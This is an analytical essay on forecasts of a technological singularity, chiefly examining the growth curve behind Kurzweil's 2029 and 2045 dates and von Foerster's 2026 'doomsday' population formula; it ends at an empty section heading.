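# Forecasts of a near technological singularity and how they shape strategy

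## What a singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a predicted time when technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee, usually because of machine intelligence. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and since the 1960s mathematicians, futurists and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have predicted when the singularity will happen. The best-known dates come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and the singularity to follow around 2045.

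Companies and governments that believe a forecast date for the singularity may change what they spend, build, regulate or hold back. How they should respond depends a good deal on which event the forecast predicts, and people have used "singularity" for events that have little in common.

### Where the word came from

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and is undefined at zero. Physicists then borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in theory.

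The earliest known use for human history is a single sentence in an obituary. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs in their familiar form could not continue past it. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words. It is Ulam's summary of a talk between two people, and it contains no date and no intelligent machine. (Ulam also remembered his friend as a very good forecaster of the Second World War who then expected another calamity almost at once, and was wrong.)

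The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect at all, doubling the cost would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

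Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that most people who quote the passage leave out that condition. He also notes that Good never used the word "singularity".

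Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt in print. The version that spread was a talk for a NASA symposium ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded". It could be reached through computers that become aware, networks that become aware, very close partnership between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. Each route leads to something smarter than a human being, which Vinge saw as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, faster technology would bring only a glut of riches.

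Vinge argued by analogy that the singularity would be a break with the past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those experiments much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of animals. Vinge thought his fellow science fiction writers were the first to feel this, because they tried to write concrete stories about the future and kept running into an "opaque wall".

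### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted all this into three schools, and the sorting has held up well.

Kurzweil's claim is **accelerating change**. Technology helps to make more technology, so change speeds up, and people who judge the future by the recent past will underestimate how much will change. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, defines the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. In his account, the curve only looks vertical to people who have not merged with their machines.

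Good's claim is about an **intelligence explosion**, a loop in which machines design better machines, with each round faster or larger than the last. It doesn't require progress to follow a smooth curve beforehand.

**The event horizon**, named after the boundary of a black hole, is Vinge's claim that minds better than ours will make a future we cannot predict. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

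The three claims support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that no one can predict what happens after that point. It also contradicts Good's claim, which implies that the trend should rise more steeply once faster minds take over the design work.

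Accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which prediction fails are separate claims, and three hypothetical cases show that each can be true without the others. In the first, investment in chips and the number of engineers working on them grow for sixty years, and computing gets cheaper at a rising rate, but no program ever learns to design a chip without people. Change accelerates without an explosion, and analysts can predict fairly well what computing will cost in ten years. In the second, chips stall for decades until somebody stumbles on a program that writes better chip-designing programs, which write better ones in turn. This is an explosion that nobody could have predicted from earlier trends. If the owners can hold the programs to that one task, outsiders may still foresee the result without understanding any of the designs, much as a beginner playing a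 chess champion can predict the loss but not the moves. In the third, progress is slow, and after forty years a government completes one machine that is cleverer than any person but too complicated for even the machine itself to improve. Once it runs the country, nobody can predict what it will do next, so there is a horizon without accelerating change or an explosion.

Some forecasters have accepted one of these claims without accepting another. The Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI risk, expected an intelligence explosion but said it did not know when. It suspected that the obstacle was the need for new insights in software, which faster chips would not supply. So evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another. A chart of falling chip prices is good evidence of acceleration but rather weak evidence that machines will soon redesign themselves.

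The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds a distinction that matters for the arithmetic. An explosion of intelligence needs better minds. An explosion of *speed* needs only faster ones. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

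2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the number of doublings would be infinite, a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but physics rules that out. Chalmers argues that the process could still continue until it reached physical limits, which are probably far beyond human thought. He uses the word "singularity" only for Good's loop, whether or not the speed becomes infinite.

### How soon, and how fast once it starts

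Four terms recur in nearly every modern forecast.

- **AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.
- **Superintelligence** is AI much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers sets the bar very high: at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
- A **timeline** is a forecast of when some named AI milestone will arrive.
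- **Takeoff** is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. People call it fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years.

A timeline answers "how soon?" and takeoff speed answers "how fast once it starts?". The two are easy to run together, because enthusiasts tend to answer "very" to both. But nothing in logic ties them. Even an intelligence explosion can be slow for a long while, if its early rounds each take years. With made-up dates:

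| | Takeoff lasts six months | Takeoff lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI at the end of 2030** | Superintelligence in mid-2031 | Superintelligence at the end of 2055 |
| **AGI at the end of 2080** | Superintelligence in mid-2081 | Superintelligence at the end of 2105 |

People have fifty more years to prepare for AGI in the far-and-fast world than in the near-and-slow one. But once it arrives, they have six months to react, rather than 25 years to pass laws, retrain workers and find out what goes wrong.

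Chalmers himself leaned toward that second world. He argued that there will be human-level AI before long, AI smarter than any human soon after that, and superintelligence soon after that. To be cautious, he took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His own guess in 2010 was that human-level AI within thirty years would be a surprise, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. Even so, he thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps within years. The steps hold only if nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, a condition that forecasters often forget to state. His examples of what might stop them are a disaster, a lack of desire to go on, and a deliberate decision to prevent it.

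In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the company's head, wrote that many there thought a near AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. He wanted AGI early because coordination seemed easier on a short timeline and because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power already in place that a new system could exploit all at once.

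The argument for preferring a short timeline with a slow takeoff seems odd at first, because a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be just as gradual and would leave decades more to prepare. The argument works only if reaching AGI early makes a slow takeoff more likely, and by enough to outweigh the lost preparation time. That is a guess, and it suits the interests of a company trying to build AGI soon.

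### An event, a date and a measure

The word's loose meaning caused practical problems in 2026, when Altman said that we are now in the singularity, Elon Musk took AI break-ins and newly solved mathematics problems as signs that it had come, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only in its "foothills". The journalist Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observed that the speakers were using the same vocabulary for different positions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of them had defined the word. To disagree with them, he therefore had to consider several possible meanings separately: technology beyond human control, people merging with AI through brain implants, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine. He concluded that none of these had arrived. They could easily come decades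 apart, and some might never come, so whether the singularity has happened depends on which one is meant.

A forecast that can turn out wrong needs an event, a date and a measure.

Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would be created between 2005 and 2030. He gave calendar years to avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", after a critic reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. He did not specify which abilities had to exceed human ones or who would decide whether they did. This omission matters because chess programs surpassed people long ago, and nobody calls that the singularity.

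Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces their more capable successors, looks like a better event to forecast, but a forecaster still has to say how much of that work the systems must do and with how much human help. Shivam calls it a threshold that one can check in principle, since a system either is doing this or isn't. In practice it comes in degrees. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of it, which he distinguished from an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy.

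The nonprofit METR estimates a "time horizon" for AI agents, which is the length of task an agent has at least an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would need. A forecast of "a time horizon of one month by the end of 2028" can be proved wrong, but it claims much less than "the singularity by the end of 2028". Forecasts that are easier to measure usually capture less of what people were worried about.

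Vinge's horizon is the hardest of the three claims to make precise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Shivam cites, compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not be able to tell from the inside when they cross the horizon. A forecaster can try to date the arrival of the minds that cause the horizon. But anyone who accepts the strong claim cannot consistently predict what happens next, including that it will go well for whoever gets there first.

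### How a date becomes a reason to act

A forecast of when AGI will arrive and how quickly superintelligence will follow can change what a company thinks it can gain, lose or prevent by moving first, even if its technology stays the same. For a company that expects AGI in fifty years, a one-year lead over its closest rival is worth about as much as it would be in any other industry. If the company instead believes that AGI is three years away and that superintelligence will follow within months, a one-year lead is longer than the whole takeoff, so it could have superintelligence before its rival has AGI. If it falls a year behind, the reverse could happen. And if it thinks the rival is careless, it may decide that getting there first is the only way to prevent a disaster.

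The same belief can also be a reason to delay, because if nobody knows how to keep such a machine docile, whoever builds one first will lose control of it.

Vinge doubted that the singularity could be delayed. He thought each advance in automation offered such a compelling economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first. This prediction about people's behavior can be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects every rival to press on has a reason to press on too. But Vinge also wrote that because people start the process, they have some freedom over the conditions in which it starts.

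Good changed his mind about whether an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity or destroy it. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat reads this line, written in the middle of the Cold War, as a hope that better thinking would rescue people from problems like the arms race. In a 1998 biographical note for an award ceremony, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He still expected the machines to be built, but he no longer believed that countries competing with one another could stop them from taking over.

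## How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

Unlike most other forecasters of the singularity, Kurzweil published the calculations behind his dates, and anyone with a calculator can repeat most of them. TIME traced his predictions about AI to a simple line chart of how much computing power a dollar buys. Kurzweil got 2045 by extending that line until it crossed a threshold he chose. For 2029, he used the same line and also assumed that researchers would work out how the brain thinks soon enough to write software for the hardware.

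### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains the chart by what he calls a law of evolution: evolution uses the products of one stage to make the next. He applies the law to both biology and technology because he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, so later experiments went faster. Computer-aided design tools help engineers design the next generation of computers. Each stage therefore tends to take less time than the one before. As a method becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself.

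Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows forever. Each one follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. He claims that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. In his account of computing, the integrated circuit is the fifth such technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected this trend to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

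Kurzweil derives from the law that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This is impossible to check, because progress has no unit. His claims about computing are easier to check, because one can count calculations and dollars. He plotted the price-performance (the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy) of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points curved upward. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2000. He called this double exponential growth, because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

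### From two equations to a curve

The mathematics is in an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computer power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

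Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, so the solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t).

To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that these grow exponentially too, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on both the power of each machine and the number of machines:

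dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

There is now an exponential inside an exponential.

None of this yields a date until somebody supplies the constants. Kurzweil doesn't measure them. He fits a curve of roughly the right shape to his machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the formula's exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys about one calculation a day. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. From 1900 onward, the first term of the exponent grows by a constant percentage each year.

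| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10½ months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The fitted curve has the shape that the equations predict, but it implies much slower growth in spending than Kurzweil expected. In the equations, the growth rate of computing rises in proportion to the resources people spend on it. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, so spending would have to rise at the same rate. Yet Kurzweil expected spending to grow tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or about 10% a year. The equations are therefore better read as an illustration of how a double exponential could arise, while the forecast rests on the fitted curve.

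The formula assumes that the growth rate will keep rising, and on that assumption $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 14 months, $1,000 would not buy that much until about 2066, 17 years later.

### How the curve compares with real chips

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity to relate computing power to intelligence. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the finer behavior of every neuron would take 10¹⁹. By the formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁹ in about 2031.

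This is why Kurzweil isn't much troubled by errors in the brain estimate. An error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by only about eight years. But that figure also depends on the curve. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that calculations per dollar double every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. At that pace, the same error would mean a delay of 21 years.

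The formula predicts far more computing power per dollar than hardware has delivered. The online post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) lists chips on sale in 2023 that gave between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000. The formula's value for that year is roughly a hundred times higher. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, the best value now available is Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip that delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. If each calculation handles eight bits, that is 4.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per $1,000, while the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026. The formula predicted that hardware would pass the TPU's figure in 2018.

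These comparisons are rough because the machines do different kinds of calculation. A census machine of 1900 added whole decimal numbers, while an AI chip multiplies huge blocks of very short numbers, and is fast because it can do little else. Even one graphics card can have several scores. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 82 trillion general-purpose operations per second but 661 trillion eight-bit operations on its specialised units. Kurzweil anticipated this problem. His figures from 2000 onward assume the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper than the ordinary kind. That is about the size of the gap in 2023, but it doesn't make the formula correct, because the higher figures for modern chips already count neural-network arithmetic.

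Kurzweil's own later numbers also fall short of the formula. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 book, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, while the formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The book's chart runs from 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil now describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling about every sixteen months. A straight line on that scale is ordinary exponential growth, which is remarkable over 84 years but isn't the double exponential that produced the dates. If computing per dollar kept doubling every sixteen months from the level of the best chip in the 2023 list, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the mid-2070s.

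The 2023 post defends the older curve. It argues that recent measurements capture only one technology, the graphics chip, as its S-curve flattens, and that a new technology may restore the long trend. The post projects that computing will be about ten times cheaper by 2030 on an ordinary exponential and closer to a thousand times cheaper on the double one. Anyone who had assumed a fixed growth rate during the twentieth century would have guessed too low. But a forecaster could use this argument to explain away almost any slowdown, by saying that the next technology hasn't arrived yet.

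### Why 2045

Even if the curve is right, getting a date from it requires a further argument. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs that argument from the book, roughly as follows.

1. One brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, perform 10²⁶.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion lots of $1,000.
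3. In the early 2030s each $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A year's new hardware will then roughly equal all human brains put together.
4. Kurzweil does not call this the singularity, because it doesn't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
5. By the mid-2040s each $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's new hardware will perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as much as all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

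Kurzweil puts the singularity at the point when $1,000 buys as much calculation as the whole human race can do. A budget of a trillion dollars would then buy a billion times as much. His figure of a billion therefore comes from the size of the budget, not from an estimate of how much intelligence it would take to overturn human life.

AI Impacts objects that nothing in the argument explains why a doubling of the world's thinking capacity every year would leave life basically intact while a billionfold increase would not. A billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive ought to have happened. As a date for a particular event it is arbitrary. Using Kurzweil's formula and holding spending at $1 trillion a year, other thresholds would have given him other dates:

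| New hardware each year, compared with all human brains | Date by the formula |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

The billionfold row gives 2049, and so does the appendix, which dates 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 to "around the year 2049". The main text puts the same level in the mid-2040s, but for 2045 the formula gives only about one-fortieth of it. The formula also reaches 10¹⁷ in 2026, while the main text puts that level in the early 2030s. To get from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing would have to double about every five months, much faster than even the formula allows. Kurzweil gives a range for the early 2030s, and the doubling time would be about eight months starting from its upper end. Four years is a small error in a forecast made forty years ahead, but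 the published equation does not produce the 2045 date.

AI Impacts also found smaller gaps. The argument compares the hardware made in a year with all existing brains, when it should compare all the hardware in use with those brains. This probably matters little if computers last only a few years. Kurzweil also argues that machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence because machines are accurate, share what they learn and always run at full capacity, but these advantages don't show that machines are better overall.

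Kurzweil has to choose 2045 himself, because his growth curve doesn't single out a date. The curve is a double exponential, which gives a finite number for any year, however late. For 2100 it gives about 10⁵⁸ calculations per second for $1,000, which is preposterous but finite. In the appendix, Kurzweil considers growth formulas that do become infinite on a definite date. He rejects them because matter and energy seem to be finite, which makes infinite knowledge hard to imagine, and because a double exponential matches his data. That seems a sensible choice, though one of those formulas would have given him a date.

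An exponential curve has no natural bend. Plotted on a linear scale up to the present, it appears to have a knee shortly before the present, and if the chart is redrawn twenty years later, the knee moves forward by about twenty years. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. About two decades later, in a talk reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates from 2022 to 2025, he said that "we're at the knee of the curve".

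### Why 2029

The 2029 forecast is for a single machine of roughly human ability, which requires more than hardware. Kurzweil accepted this from the start, saying in 2001 that enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that the organisation and content of the software mattered just as much.

Kurzweil's plan for the software was to copy the brain's methods. In a Q&A about his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected brain-level hardware to cost about $1,000 by 2020 and effective models of every brain region to exist by the mid-2020s. Engineers would add what they learned from those models to existing AI tools, and both hardware and software would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. To support this, he cited two more exponential trends, saying that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases of brain scans and models were both doubling every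 year. In a Big Think video interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said researchers would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029.

Kurzweil's argument is weak where it moves from data to understanding. A scanner that captures twice as much detail doesn't double anyone's understanding, and AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never expresses the pace of software progress in years or compares it with the pace of hardware progress. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen centred his 2011 criticism on this step. He argued that understanding of complicated natural systems tends to slow down because each discovery reveals more that scientists have to explain. He called this slowdown the "complexity brake", and faster computers would not remove it.

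Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and compresses to perhaps 30 to 100 million. It specifies the basic wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats that pattern billions of times. This is a decent argument that the design is finite and not hopelessly large, but it doesn't show how long people will need to decode it. Even a short set of rules can take a long time to understand. Chess players, for example, needed centuries to work out how to use one page of rules well.

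Allen was right to doubt that brain science would supply the software on time. Engineers built GPT-4 and Gemini, which Kurzweil cites in 2024 as steps toward general intelligence, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a working model of the human brain. But Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would make much of the software problem easier. In his 2024 book, he recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks, in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would make the networks far more capable, but died in 1971 before he could try it. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than were available then. By Kurzweil's figures, computing's price-performance rose about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and these networks began to work.

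Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date but changed his reason for it. A machine that passes his test that year would vindicate the date and his emphasis on hardware, but not his plan to reverse-engineer the brain.

Kurzweil's measure for this forecast is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish it from a human in a text conversation. Alan Turing, who proposed the idea in 1950, left the details open. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass by 2029, and they wrote detailed rules. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and it has to rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges order the candidates from most to least human. Kurzweil says this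 version of the test is much harder than others.

The bet can settle whether a machine passed the Turing test, but not whether passing amounts to human-level intelligence. In a 2024 interview on Science Friday, Kurzweil said that in 1999 he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI by 2029, and he described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do. Typed conversation covers a lot of that but not, for example, running a laboratory for a year. A system could also outperform people at most intellectual work and still fail the test because it wasn't trained to hide its abilities. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide them to pass, because a candidate who solves any mathematics problem instantly is obviously not a person.

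### Can the curve go on, and who chose the points?

The physicist Theodore Modis objected that exponentials in nature don't last. Rabbits in a new country multiply until they run out of grass, and their numbers follow an S-curve whose early part looks just like an exponential. Modis thought technological change as a whole would also follow an S-curve, and that its fastest period might already be here.

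Kurzweil accepts that growth in each computing technology eventually levels off, but argues that the overall trend continues as new technologies replace old ones. Computing had already moved from one technology to another at least four times without the trend stopping. He wrote in 2001 that growth wouldn't approach ultimate physical limits in this century, but his own formula makes that doubtful. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that known physics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and the formula reaches this level for $1,000 in about 2090. That is still decades after 2045, so Kurzweil can accept an eventual limit without changing his date.

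It is harder for Kurzweil to show that the next technology will arrive on time. Four successful transitions from one technology to the next are encouraging, but that is a small sample, and all four happened while the industry was growing from almost nothing. A gap of ten or fifteen years between technologies would ruin a forecast for 2029, even though it would hardly show on a chart covering two centuries.

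Critics have also complained that Kurzweil picked the events on his longest charts, which run from the first cells to the personal computer. According to the 2001 essay, primitive life took billions of years, Cambrian body plans took tens of millions, and our own species took hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000, major changes took a century or two, and now they take a few years. The steps do get shorter, but people remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list of milestones will be crowded near the end. Someone writing in 1900 could have listed the railway, the telegraph, anaesthesia and the telephone and concluded that a singularity was near.

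Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists that other people and institutions had compiled, and found the same acceleration in them. That answers the charge that he cherry-picked, but it doesn't remove the bias toward recent events, which the other compilers presumably shared. This bias affects the computing chart much less, because a machine's speed and price don't depend on whether historians find it important. Kurzweil also takes the 2045 date from that chart, so the objection weakens his grand theory more than it weakens the date.

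### What the word has meant to Kurzweil

Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045 since 2005, but his description of the event has changed. In 2005, he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. By 2011, he was predicting that people would have expanded the intelligence of the whole human-machine civilization a billionfold by 2045, according to IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011). In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he described the singularity as the point when humans "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created.

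When asked to define the singularity on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil said it was where computers change people's view of what is important and "change who we are", but he gave no multiple. In the 2024 book he again gave one, writing that people would connect their brains to computers in the cloud and give themselves "millions" of times the computing power they were born with. The same year, he told TIME that people would merge with AI to become "much smarter".

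The shift from machines to merged minds is partly one of emphasis, since Kurzweil was already writing about a merger in 2005. But his measure did change. In 2005 he compared a year's output of hardware with all of humanity, while in the 2024 book he measures how much people's own minds are enlarged. The number also fell by a factor of up to a thousand. A threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by seven years on the 2005 formula, or by thirteen at the 2024 book's sixteen-month doubling time. Slower growth in computing would push the date back. Kurzweil has not published a new calculation that combines these two effects and again arrives at 2045. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, the New Republic's review of the 2024 book, called his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

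## Dates taken from population and economic growth

Kurzweil's double exponential never becomes infinite, so he had to pick a threshold to get a date. Other forecasters have used hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. A hyperbolic formula becomes infinite on a definite date. The best-known one gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

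### A formula with a date in it

Let W be the size of a population or an economy, and suppose that

dW/dt = kW^a

where k and a are constants. Dividing by W gives the percentage growth rate, kW^(a−1). If a is 1, the rate is always k and growth is exponential. If a is above 1, the rate rises as W gets bigger.

The case a = 2 is the easiest to solve. Dividing both sides by W² and integrating gives

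1/W = 1/W₀ − kt

where W₀ is the size at the start. The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(kW₀). At that moment W is infinite, and mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

If W₀ = 1 and k = 0.01, growth starts at 1% a year and W becomes infinite after 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, and growth is then 2% a year. The next doubling takes 25 years, the one after that 12½, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century, as in Chalmers's sum for computers that speed up their own designers. Steady growth of 1% a year would multiply W by only 2.7 over the same century.

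The number of years left is 1 divided by the product of (a − 1) and the current growth rate. With a = 2, a quantity growing at 2% a year has 50 years left. If it is still growing at 2% ten years later, it still has 50 years left, so the predicted date is now ten years later than before.

### Friday the 13th

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* about human population. They collected 24 estimates covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

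N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the a = 2 case. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so naming a Friday the 13th was evidently a joke, as the economist Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out. (It was also von Foerster's birthday.)

The reasoning behind the curve was that most animals compete harder for food as their numbers grow, but people can talk to one another and cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster. The three also applied the formula to the population figures of each ruler's day and calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was accurate to within ten years.

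| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 *Science* published a follow-up by Umpleby, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead in 1994, but according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it began to fall behind in about 1993.

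The formula's growth rate was wrong well before that. Real growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gave 1.7%. The real rate then fell, while the formula's rate kept rising and reached 2.1% around 1980. The population was already larger than the formula predicted, so it took more than a decade to fall below the predicted figure. By 2023 the formula required growth of 25% a year. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age, so each of them would have needed to have a baby that year, and nobody could have died.

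Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, summarize economist Michael Kremer's model, which explains both the fit and its failure. Each person has some chance of a useful idea, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. Better knowledge produces more food, and people have more children until everyone is back at subsistence. Population therefore keeps pace with knowledge, and its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which means a = 2. The model implies that among regions cut off from each other, those with more people should have progressed faster. Eurasia and Africa did pull ahead of the Americas, and the Americas ahead of Australia and Tasmania. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another good fit to world totals.

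More food stopped leading to more children in the twentieth century. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he cites is that modern production rewards education, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. If the population in Kremer's model stops growing, knowledge grows at a constant rate and there is no singularity.

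Von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly below half that level. In their subtitle, they claimed only that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That was true, but readers could not tell from it whether such growth would continue.

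### Later attempts

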